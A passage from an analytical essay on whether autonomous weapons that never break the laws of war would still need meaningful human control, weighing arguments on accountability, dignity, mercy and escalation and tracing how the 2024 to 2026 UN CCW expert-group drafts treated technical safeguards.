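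Amodei made one objection that sounds more permanent, which is that without proper oversight, nobody can rely on these weapons to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. But he added that the weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today", so he seems to expect that somebody could build them. He didn't say whether proper oversight would require a person to approve each attack.

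His objection to mass surveillance is permanent. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and software that tracked citizens more reliably would only make it worse. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, he again based the weapons exception on reliability and the surveillance exception on fundamental rights.

The Pentagon's public reply was mostly about who gets to decide, which Anthropic could not have settled with test results. Emil Michael, an under-secretary, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). By Amodei's account, the Pentagon also threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the safeguards. The two sides in the best-known dispute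 about fully autonomous weapons in 2026 disagreed about whether the technology was ready and who should judge that, but neither claimed that a reliable weapon would still be wrong.

### The presumption that Human Rights Watch rejects

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, answers 16 arguments against a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Several of its answers would no longer hold if the technology improved enough. One is that machines are unlikely to learn to read a person's intentions from tone of voice or facial expression. Another is that large programs will behave in ways their makers can't foresee.

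It also appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. It concedes that nobody has proved whether a technical fix would work or fail. This argument is reasonable under uncertainty, but good evidence that a fix works would weaken it.

But Human Rights Watch also rejects what it calls the "false presumption" that technology can address all the dangers. It names three dangers that it considers unrelated to technical progress: nobody would be accountable for the weapons' unlawful acts, delegating life-and-death decisions is immoral, and the weapons would start an arms race.

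We can test these claims, and the argument that the law requires human judgement, by imagining a weapon that never errs. Here, "never errs" means only that the weapon never breaks international humanitarian law. This generously assumes that every legal question has a right answer, although lawyers disagree about some, and that no enemy can hack the software. The weapon still selects its own targets, so its crew does not know whom it will kill.

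### Must a person make the legal judgement?

The philosopher Peter Asaro treats whether a machine could apply the laws of war well as a separate question from whether it should. In his view, the law gives people a duty to consider the lives at stake before they take them, and a machine that reaches the right result has not fulfilled that duty for them.

Asaro compares this with a court. A program that predicted every correct verdict would still not give the accused a trial, because a trial includes the right to challenge how a rule applies and to have a person weigh the challenge. He adds that armies pass authority down from one responsible person to another, and that each must supervise the next. A weapon is not a responsible person, so no officer can pass authority to it. If software did become better than soldiers at recognising civilians, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers.

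The ICRC also holds that people may not delegate the legal judgement, a position that a perfect weapon would make somewhat harder to defend. A commander with such a weapon could meet the ICRC's demand for certainty that every possible strike is lawful without even looking at a map. Only the ban on delegation would then rule out using the weapon this way.

Heller replies that the law is better suited to machines than critics admit. Its main rules place people and objects in one of two categories, such as combatant or civilian, or fighting or surrendering, mostly by what an observer can see. A soldier who privately wants to surrender has not surrendered until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks it is the reason frightened soldiers can follow the rules at all. His account fits distinction much better than proportionality, which depends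 on how much an attack matters to the campaign.

The comparison with a court is also weaker than it looks, because nobody gets a hearing before a lawful attack in war. The law allows an artillery crew to shell a trench without considering each man in it, and most artillery fire would be illegal if somebody had to think about each victim first.

Asaro can answer that somebody did think about that trench on that day. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue similarly about reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there. They argue that these soldiers still understand what killing a person means and can take responsibility for it. On this view, the law requires a human to decide on the particular attack but not to know who the victim will be.

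The text of the law partly supports each side. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are plainly people. But it leaves open whether they can fulfil the duty by sending a device they know will check every target perfectly. Commanders already rely on radar and cameras for part of the checking.

Asaro's argument would therefore still apply to a weapon that never erred only if the law requires a person to judge each attack, not merely that attacks be lawful. The existing rules can be read this way, but the reading is not obvious. States could settle the matter by writing the requirement into a treaty.

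### Who would answer for the deaths?

In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He then imagined an autonomous weapon committing a war crime and asked who that could be. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could behave unexpectedly. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't foresee the choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow compared such weapons with child soldiers, who can act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do.

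Human Rights Watch makes a legal version of the argument. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a weapon has no state of mind. Commanders are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but a weapon's malfunction isn't a crime, and a commander can't punish a weapon. Victims could try to sue, but governments and their arms suppliers have broad immunity, at least in the United States.

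A weapon that never erred would cause no war crimes, so none would go unpunished. Human Rights Watch is therefore wrong to describe the accountability gap as unrelated to technical progress. The gap consists of unlawful attacks that nobody answers for, and there would be fewer of them as weapons improved. But it would close completely only if the error rate were zero, because an army that uses a weapon often enough will make some wrongful attacks even at a very low error rate, possibly with nobody to blame for them.

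Sparrow's principle covers lawful killings too. But a commander who sends a weapon that never errs can justify her decision, because she knows it will attack only targets she is entitled to attack. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame commanders for what they could not foresee. This commander can foresee that the attack will be lawful, even though she can't foresee which enemy soldier will die.

Some lawyers deny that even imperfect weapons create much of a gap in responsibility. Heller considers the gap greatly overstated and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. Prosecutors could charge a commander who knowingly sent an unsuitable weapon into a crowded street, and the state would owe reparations for unlawful attacks regardless of who was at fault.

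The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini answer that reparations cannot replace punishment, because paying for damage does not condemn the person who caused it. That's true, but human control doesn't guarantee punishment either. People made every decision in the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon disciplined none of them.

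Responsibility is thus a serious objection to the weapons that armies can actually build, and hardly an objection at all to a perfect one.

### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN until 2016, thought a machine could not do justice to the gravity of using force "even if it may be more accurate than humans". He thought a person must make a new decision each time force is used. Heyns (2017) calls the alternative "death by algorithm".

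Others base the same objection on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a human being as a mere object. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill abandons the idea of human dignity.

Campaigners also have a tactical reason to use the argument. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, recommend it partly because it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than the argument about distinction. They also worry that focusing only on distinction implies that these weapons may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe.

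Critics who say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity must explain why being killed by one is worse for the victim than being killed by another weapon. If two soldiers die in the same trench at the same moment, one from a shell whose crew never saw him and one from an autonomous drone, it's hard to say what extra wrong the second man has suffered. Leonard Kahn (2022) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that critics need a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity, and that they haven't agreed on one. The killer's distance doesn't qualify, because cruise missiles also kill from far away. The killer's ignorance of who the victims are doesn't qualify either, since that is normal for artillery. The lack of any chance of mercy at the last moment is also true of a bullet in flight.

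Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, thinks that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too. She supports a ban but advises campaigners not to base their case on dignity alone.

Heller raises a different objection to the dignity argument. He maintains that a weapon only carries out rules that people wrote, so no victim dies by a machine's decision. Schwarz and Renic reply that writing a rule for targets nobody can yet name differs from deciding to kill at the moment of killing. Both points are correct, since a person did decide, but earlier and about a category of targets. The dignity argument holds only if that difference in timing and detail matters a great deal to the person who dies.

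In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow tries to explain why human control might matter even if a weapon never erred. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even enemies owe each other a minimal kind of personal relationship, in which the attacker acknowledges that the target is a person. If the robot itself does the killing, nobody stands in that relationship to the victim. But Sparrow openly admits a weakness in this argument, which is that if the robot is only a means by which its users kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

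Conventions can still matter morally. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, but the laws of war still forbid it. There is some evidence of a convention against killing by machine. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56% opposed these weapons. The most common reason, which 34% of all respondents gave, was that humans should always make decisions about life and death. But conventions change, so an objection that no engineer could remove might still fade as people got used to the weapons.

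The most common reply to the dignity argument is that human control could lead to more civilian deaths. If controlled weapons would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous ones 60, insisting on control would mean 40 more deaths, and Heller asks what moral argument could justify that. This is a very good question about a weapon that makes fewer errors than people do, but it has less force for a weapon that makes none, provided that the person has only a veto. Everything such a weapon proposes is lawful, so the person can cancel a lawful attack but can't cause an unlawful one. Heller concludes that we want people out of the loop once we can trust the weapon, but this doesn't follow from a concern for compliance with the law, since the veto wouldn't affect compliance.

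A veto has other drawbacks. It takes time and needs a radio link, and cancelling a strike on a rocket launcher may lead to deaths in the town the launcher hits next. It also burdens whoever holds it. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that states ought to use autonomous weapons once these obey the law as well as the average remotely piloted drone and its crew, partly because fewer people would suffer from making decisions about life and death. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, values that burden because people who feel it are more reluctant to kill.

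The dignity argument applies equally to a weapon that never erred, because it doesn't depend on performance. Its crucial premise is that how a decision is made can wrong a person even if the law allows an army to kill them. Many thoughtful people accept this premise and many don't, and it is hard to see what evidence would change either group's mind.

### People whom the law lets a soldier kill

Human control also allows people to spare someone they could lawfully kill, a benefit that does not depend on a theory of dignity. The laws of war permit attacks on certain people but rarely require them. American snipers in Afghanistan let a young goatherd live while she reported their position, though killing her may well have been lawful. A weapon that never erred could have killed her, since a lawful attack would not count as an error.

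Human Rights Watch warns that a ruler with unfeeling weapons would not have to worry about troops refusing to fire on a crowd. A weapon that never erred would also hold its fire if the killing were unlawful, but only until the ruler had its software changed.

Heller answers that fear and anger do more harm in battle than compassion does good. He also thinks that sparing lawful targets makes war less humane on balance because of its unintended consequences. For example, a scout who is spared may guide an attack that kills ten people. But a perfect weapon again changes the comparison between compassion and anger, because a person with only a veto can act on compassion but can't act on anger, except by letting through a lawful attack.

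Programmers could build in some mercy with a rule against attacking anyone who looks like a child. That rule would have protected the girl. But programmers would have to think of each such case beforehand, and mercy matters most in the cases the rules don't cover.

This seems the best reason to keep a person in control of even a perfect weapon. It depends only on the premise that the law sets a minimum and that people sometimes see good reasons to do better. It applies to attacks on people, or on vehicles and buildings with people inside, but gives no reason to supervise a gun that shoots down missiles. Nobody knows how often soldiers spare people in this way, so its practical importance is uncertain.

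### Perfect weapons and faster wars

Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to cause an arms race, and quotes an open letter from more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts, who predicted that the weapons would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow. Some of the dangers it describes come from faults, and a perfect weapon would remove them. One weapon's malfunction could set off a whole swarm and provoke retaliation, and states in a hurry might field barely tested weapons.

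Eliminating errors would make these weapons more likely to spread, though. More governments and armed groups would want a cheap weapon that always found the right target, and some of them would change the software's definition of the right target. The weapon would comply perfectly with the law only as long as its owner chose to keep the version of the software that made it do so.

Speed is a danger even if nobody tampers with anything. Suppose two hostile fleets protect themselves with perfect weapons that return fire automatically. One fleet sinks an uncrewed patrol boat, the other hits the launcher responsible, and each reply takes 20 seconds. Within five minutes there have been 15 strikes, all on military objectives with no civilians nearby, and neither government has had time to meet. Distinction and proportionality regulate individual attacks, so weapons that comply with both could still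 draw governments into a war they don't want.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly say that people escalate too, often out of fear and anger, which machines lack. They can also propose a fix, for example software that responds once to an attack and then waits. That would be a good rule, but it works by giving the decision back to people. The escalation argument for human control therefore still holds if governments need time to decide and would sometimes use it to hold back.

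It supports control by an admiral who could halt all firing, which might prevent a war. Having a sailor approve each target within the 20 seconds would not slow the exchange. Control within one navy also cannot stop other states from acquiring the weapons, which would take an agreement between governments.

### When control is partly a matter of design

So far human control has meant something that a person does around the time of an attack. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a broader account, in which a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

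- *Tracking:* the system responds to the moral reasons that the relevant people have, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing:* at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Meeting the tracking condition is largely a job for engineers. The truck-hunting weapon meets it poorly if it keeps attacking when families start fleeing in similar trucks, and better if it detects them and stops. No sensor can meet the tracing condition, because it concerns people. An officer who sends the weapon without understanding its limits fails this condition even if all goes well. The account also explains what is wrong with a reviewer who approves every name on a list after a glance, because the system then responds to the reviewer's reasons no better than it would without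 a reviewer.

On this account, a perfect weapon could be under meaningful human control even with nobody watching it, because it would respond to every legally relevant fact and a well-informed commander would take responsibility for sending it. Technical fixes would then be part of human control rather than an alternative to it.

But commanders also have reasons other than legal ones. Suppose a navy sends a perfect underwater weapon on a 30-day patrol, and the two governments agree a ceasefire on the twelfth day. On the thirteenth, the weapon meets an enemy warship. The ship is still a military objective and there are no civilians nearby, so the weapon can sink it without breaching the rules of distinction, proportionality or precautions. Doing so would still break the ceasefire, which is now the navy's most important reason not to attack.

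Better sonar would not help, because it cannot detect the ceasefire, but a receiver would if the weapon needed a new permission code every day. Both devices are technical fixes, but only the receiver adds to human control, because it brings the weapon a new human decision, while better sonar just improves its aim.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat human control as a matter of degree. They give people three jobs: to catch the weapon's mistakes, to be accountable for its attacks, and to ensure that decisions about people's lives come from a moral agent. How much control those jobs require depends on the mission, the place and the weapon's design. They adapt a five-level scale of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

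| Level | What the person and the program do | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the normal rule |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere, as the normal rule |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning, or attacks on people in places without civilians |
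| 4 | The program selects and attacks while a person can override it | Purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks alone | Almost nowhere, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

Levels 3 to 5 are exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally. Weapons that loiter, keep learning or operate in swarms would usually need level 1 or 2, because their behaviour is harder to predict.

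In this scheme, engineers can help a weapon qualify for less supervision by making it more predictable, but they can't grant the exception themselves. A perfect weapon would make the first job unnecessary and the second much easier. The third would remain wherever the targets are people, and it depends on the same disputed premise as the dignity argument. Someone who rejects that premise and isn't persuaded by the arguments about mercy and escalation could accept a perfect weapon at level 5.

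Commanders can also try to exercise control beforehand, through the written "advance control directives" that *Meaningful human command* adapts from medicine. Human Rights Watch objects that control during design and deployment isn't meaningful, mainly because nobody can predict how a complex program will behave afterwards. Much of that objection wouldn't apply to a weapon that never erred.

The comparison with medicine remains flawed. Unlike the patient, a commander can still choose after launch, unless the army has sent the weapon where no message can reach it. The commander's directive also concerns other people's lives, not the commander's own body.

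Whether a commander still wants an attack when the weapon strikes depends mostly on how long ago she ordered it. If she ordered a ten-minute attack on warships at sea, she almost certainly still wants it. If the weapon strikes thirty days after her order, she may have changed her mind, retired or died, but it will carry out the order just as accurately.

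## How have UN talks treated technical safeguards?

Delegates at the UN talks have mostly argued about whether safeguards for imperfect weapons, such as testing, limits and shut-off devices, should be legal duties, good practice or a list each army can choose from. They have spent little time on weapons that never err. The texts they have produced treat safeguards as ways for people to exercise control, not as replacements for it. But the wording lets an army exercise much of that control in advance, through design. In the last week of the talks, in September 2026, governments cut several phrases that would have made this harder.

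### From humanitarian benefits to risk mitigation

In March 2018 the United States gave the GGE a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. It described five: munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better information about where civilians are, better forecasts of what a strike will do, automated selection and engagement of targets, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. The United States concluded that states should encourage such technology instead of stigmatising it.

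Much of this would also help a commander whose weapons have no autonomy. An artillery officer can use a map of civilians and a forecast of blast damage just as well, and self-destruct mechanisms are older than modern software. The only items here that favor autonomy itself are automated targeting and robots that can risk waiting before firing, and the argument for them is close to Arkin's.

In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. One makes risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any weapon that uses the new technology. Others keep people responsible for decisions about weapons and allow human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles don't settle how far strong safeguards can make up for a weak human role.

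Under the group's 2019 report, states must also consider the risk of civilian casualties and precautions against it and, as appropriate, the risks of unintended engagements, loss of control, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. Russia read this passage aloud in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The duty is light, because a manufacturer can consider the risk of losing control of a drone without changing anything.

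In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles that would have prohibited only what IHL already prohibits. The articles listed monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms, which the 2018 paper had presented as a benefit of autonomy, among the precautions an army could take. In its own report that year, the group tied safeguards more closely to people. It said that control over these weapons is needed to uphold IHL, and so called on states to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. It also called on them to train operators.

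The older idea that technology can reduce harm persists. UN General Assembly Resolution 80/57 recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians better "in certain circumstances", and reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL. Russia still maintains that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm.

### What the drafts required

The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced the rolling text in 2024. He told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that delegates had spent 30 days in formal meetings on the subject over three years.

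Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists drafts from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. A more complete draft followed in December 2025. In den Bosch turned the text into a draft final report in July 2026, suggested changes in August and circulated a revision on 3 September, the day before the talks ended.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft. Automatic UN transcripts, which are not official records, show what delegates argued about afterwards. Human Rights Watch has described what the final report kept and left out. Paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so the table is organized by subject.

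| Safeguard | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft and August suggestions | Last week and final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed to comply with international law | Kept, with specific measures; the August wording is "control and human judgement" | Kept, but without the reference to ethical considerations |
| Limits on operation | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements; a set perimeter; military objects only | Restriction to military objects removed in July; number of engagements dropped in August | The ICRC and others ask for both to return |
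| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Apparently kept among the control measures | The chair reports that measures for exercising control remain |
| Learning in use | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning | Apparently kept | A rule on mission parameters is still in the text on the last day |
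| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations | Realistic and variable environments in July; "realistic" dropped in August | Russia proposes a shorter version with realistic simulations; the US wants a closer link to IHL |
| Bias | Prevent and mitigate bias in systems and data, and automation bias, "as much as possible" | Kept, with AI models added to the sources of bias | The US and UK agree that the duty needs no such qualifier |
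| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | All present | Explainability gone by 3 September, the others by the final report |

The December draft left out the word "predictable" but kept part of the idea. It prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it made states responsible for ensuring that users could anticipate and control the effects of the systems they used.

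A commander can sometimes anticipate a weapon's effects without being able to predict what it will do. If an army confines an erratic drone to an empty stretch of desert, she can anticipate that nobody will be hurt, even though the drone may fly anywhere in it. In a town, she would have to predict the drone's behavior to anticipate its effects. An army can therefore meet a rule that requires commanders to anticipate effects with either tighter limits on the weapon's use or better software, whereas a rule that requires predictability demands decent software however tightly the army limits that use.

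Tests and reviews also need repeating when software changes. The December draft called for a review of any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Pakistan thought such reviews mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia called the clause superfluous on the grounds that a legal review already covers it. The US proposed that states review only modifications that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful.

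The American version is tidy, but it depends on a conclusion that the review is supposed to reach. An army that retrains its recognition software may not know whether the new version can still tell buses from trucks until someone has reviewed it. The December wording is easier to apply because it starts from what the engineers changed.

### The dispute over predictability

The four disputed terms come from engineering. On 3 September, a delegate from Nottingham University proposed definitions of reliability and predictability that were close to the usual ones. The delegate defined traceability as recording and keeping enough data to reconstruct what a system did, and explainability as being able to understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour.

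Suppose a drone built to attack army trucks hits a school bus. Its reliability depends on how often it confuses buses with trucks, which can be measured in trials. The error was predictable if the crew knew that the drone made this mistake at dusk. The attack is traceable if a log stored the camera images and the software's scores. It is explainable if someone can work out why the software scored that bus as an army truck. With a neural network, explainability is usually the hardest of the four to provide.

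Pakistan made the fullest case for the four concepts, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. The text required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with IHL. They can do this only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave, and their assessment is worth little unless the weapon consistently behaves that way. After an attack, investigators can't hold anyone accountable unless they can establish what happened. Pakistan called the concepts the "load-bearing connection" between the rules on control and those on accountability.

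Switzerland made a similar argument, asking how an army could assess collateral damage if it could not predict a weapon's effects. Ukraine considered the requirement common sense, because any responsible user wants a predictable and reliable weapon.

The objections came in several forms:

- *Russia* found the concepts unclear, both in meaning and in how armies would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the bare words.
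- *The United States* argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It wanted every measure tied to an existing rule, such as distinction or precautions in attack.
- *Israel* objected most strongly to "traceable", because it saw no precise standard in the word and no clear relation to IHL.
- *Türkiye* said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and asked for "adequately" or a similar qualifier.
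- *The United Arab Emirates* supported predictability and reliability in general, but warned against treating terms without an agreed definition as absolute technical requirements.

Türkiye's objection is sound, but it was easy to meet by adding a qualifier. France, Australia and Singapore supported one, and Pakistan said it would consider any. The American point about existing law is also correct, but Switzerland replied that the paragraph used "should", so it could recommend something useful even where the law doesn't require it. That answer seems good enough, since the text was not a treaty and did not claim that every recommendation was already law.

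That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom raised a subtler problem with the word "traceable". Some delegates seemed to think it meant tracing an attack back to a responsible person, but in engineering it means reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output. The British delegate suggested keeping "explainable" and leaving out "traceable", but the next morning's draft kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable".

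Chile, Peru, Austria, Pakistan and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss. That afternoon the US said it would prefer to delete the whole paragraph, and Israel agreed. Ireland, Austria, Panama, Belgium and Peru opposed deleting all of it, and several offered to look for other wording. In den Bosch set the paragraph aside for informal talks. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report mentions none of the four concepts.

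If that is right, the result is weaker on one point than the US's own proposal from two days earlier. That proposal would have had states test the reliability of weapons, including the functions that identify, select and engage targets.

The remaining requirement, according to In den Bosch's summary, is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. This covers much of predictability and some of reliability, since nobody can understand a weapon's likely effects without some idea of how reliable it is. It covers much less of traceability, because a crew can understand a weapon well without storing any record of what it does. The final report also contains measures on responsibility and accountability, but investigators will find these hard to apply to a drone that destroyed its only log when it exploded. A duty to keep records would have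 made investigators less dependent on the kind of luck Ukrainian specialists had in Zaporizhzhia, at least if the investigators worked for the state that owned the weapon.

### A minimum or a menu?

The texts list specific measures for exercising control, such as limits on targets, time and area. It matters whether an army must take all of them. Suppose a commander sends a truck-hunting drone to a road near a town with a one-hour timer but no limit on its area and no way to call it off. The commander has broken the rules if all the measures are required, but could cite the timer as compliance if an army may choose among them.

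The ICRC told delegates that the measures "are all required", though their details will vary. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, it pointed out that the measures were already general. They set no maximum area or duration, and some required only that a user be able to do something, such as limit the weapon, not that the user always do it. The ICRC argued that making such modest measures optional would leave them meaningless.

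Canada disagreed. It did not consider the measures to be existing or cumulative obligations, and thought states should choose among them according to their circumstances. This position has some merit, because a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water doesn't need every safeguard that a drone near a town does. But the ICRC's version already allows for the difference, since the gun's crew could satisfy the area limit by restricting it to a wide area of empty sea.

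Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make safeguards optional. The 3 September draft added to this concern by inserting "as feasible" in the paragraph on the circumstances that people should consider. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. In intense fighting, an army could then claim that monitoring its software was not feasible. IHL requires only feasible precautions, so the phrase is legitimate, but the duty to take precautions already includes it. Repeating it in a paragraph about human judgement suggests that that judgement may be optional.

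Delegates treated the same words quite differently in the paragraphs on bias, where the draft asked states to reduce bias "as feasible". The UK, Switzerland and Belgium preferred the earlier "as much as possible". Norway pointed out that the paragraphs already used "should", so no state had to do the impossible. The US then proposed removing the qualifier, and the UK agreed. In den Bosch announced that "feasible" had been dropped.

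In *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked states to turn the recommendations on testing, review and bias into binding rules through negotiation. The coalition raised bias again in September. Developers can try to correct software that misjudges people by sex, race or disability, but the coalition wants the international response to include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

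The ICRC proposed the same ban as a new paragraph in its August paper. States would never develop or use LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of breaking IHL, because they would also encounter wounded or surrendering soldiers. It gave two further reasons that don't depend on how well the software works in battle. Police and security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

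The ICRC's other amendment would restrict LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon programmed to attack the bus during that time could strike after it has gone back to carrying civilians. Earlier drafts had a similar rule, and the ICRC asked for its return. The December version was looser than the ICRC's because it referred only to "military objects", which an army could read as including a bus that soldiers were using.

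These amendments would turn an engineering choice, the content of the target profile, into law. They would shorten the list of targets so that the software faced fewer of the cases it handles badly, but they would not make the weapon better at recognising what remains on the list.

### Does the control have to be human at the time?

For most of the talks, drafts referred to "human judgement and control". In den Bosch changed this to "control and human judgement" in August 2026. Delegations cared about the new order because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

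Israel welcomed the change, explaining that the old wording made it easy to read the phrase as requiring continuous control over a weapon in operation. In practice, Israel argued, people can exercise judgement through system design, operational settings, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. The UK, which supported the new word order, replied that human mechanisms are only one part of a wider set of controls, some governing people and others the equipment. Two days later the Nottingham delegate asked the group to put "human" back before "control". Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

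One proposal would have required people to remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore explained why some armed forces resist such a rule, using the example of an air-defence system that has only seconds to react to an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene in a meaningful way. The example is fair, but it concerns missiles and aircraft. A drone that hunts trucks for an hour gives a person plenty of time to change their mind, so a rule could reasonably require more control over it.

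Türkiye stated its position for the record on the last day, according to the United Nations transcript. It understands the references to control and human judgement as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It reads the rule on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised. It also rejects any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data, a position that would limit what other governments could check.

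Like Türkiye, the ICRC accepts that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It holds that people must instead control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this view, a commander can exercise control by choosing an empty area and a short time, without touching the weapon again. The two disagree over the words "specific attack". However well the makers design a weapon, they haven't judged the road, the hour or the people who will be there, and no setting they choose in the factory can count as that judgement.

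Russia calls human control an important element of complying with international humanitarian law, but would let each state choose its forms and methods. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. Its position gives armies the most freedom to count a technical safeguard as human control, because a state that chooses its own method can choose programming. Russia can argue that no single method would suit armies with different equipment and doctrine. That is a reason to make the rule flexible, but a rule hardly binds a state that alone decides whether it has complied.

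The American delegation said it was willing to work with most of the safeguard concepts, provided that the text explained how each measure serves compliance with international humanitarian law. It feared that the text would misstate the law if it created a separate standard of control or a separate duty to understand a weapon. Pakistan and Ireland were open to tying the measures more closely to compliance but wanted to keep them.

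That compromise weakens the case for human control, because if control matters only for helping an army obey the law, a machine that obeyed the law without it would make it pointless. The December draft made this argument slightly harder to make by requiring due regard for "ethical considerations" as well as a human assessment of legal obligations. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text cuts the ethical reference and narrows the scope from all international law to IHL. In den Bosch describes the scope a little more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Neither scope includes ethical considerations such as sparing a person whom the law allows a soldier to kill.

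The UN texts don't endorse the claim that good enough programming can replace human control. None of the known drafts exempts a weapon from the need for control because it is reliable. The December draft placed the duties of IHL on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and presented limits and shut-off devices as ways for states to ensure human judgement and control. The final report keeps the requirement of control and human judgement. A state that removed people from the process because its software had passed every test would go against the structure of these texts.

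A state could, however, get much of the same result less openly by having people set the target profile, area and duration months ahead, calling this human judgement exercised in planning, and letting the weapon operate without further human input. The texts don't specify how soon before an attack people must exercise that judgement. The ICRC's reading would rule out this arrangement because nobody would have judged the particular attack, while Israel's reading might allow it.

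### Safeguards that somebody has to build in

It matters whether the rules also apply to the people who design the weapon. An army can choose a smaller search area an hour before launch, but it can't add an independent shut-off switch or a data recorder to a drone built without one.

The December draft required designers and developers to take the prohibitions and measures into account. It also asked states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, with an exception for training and countermeasures. By September, Türkiye wanted the paragraph on manufacturing deleted. It argued that IHL governs the use of weapons, and that states ban production only in treaties negotiated for that purpose, as they did with chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September, saying that "shall" implied a treaty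 while "should" risked watering down existing duties, according to the United Nations transcript.

Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and others regretted this but still supported the draft. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also removed references to design and development. In den Bosch nevertheless describes risk-mitigation measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The two accounts are compatible because testing and legal review take place before a weapon is used, whether or not a text mentions design. Still, the removal left less in the report that clearly addresses manufacturers' work.

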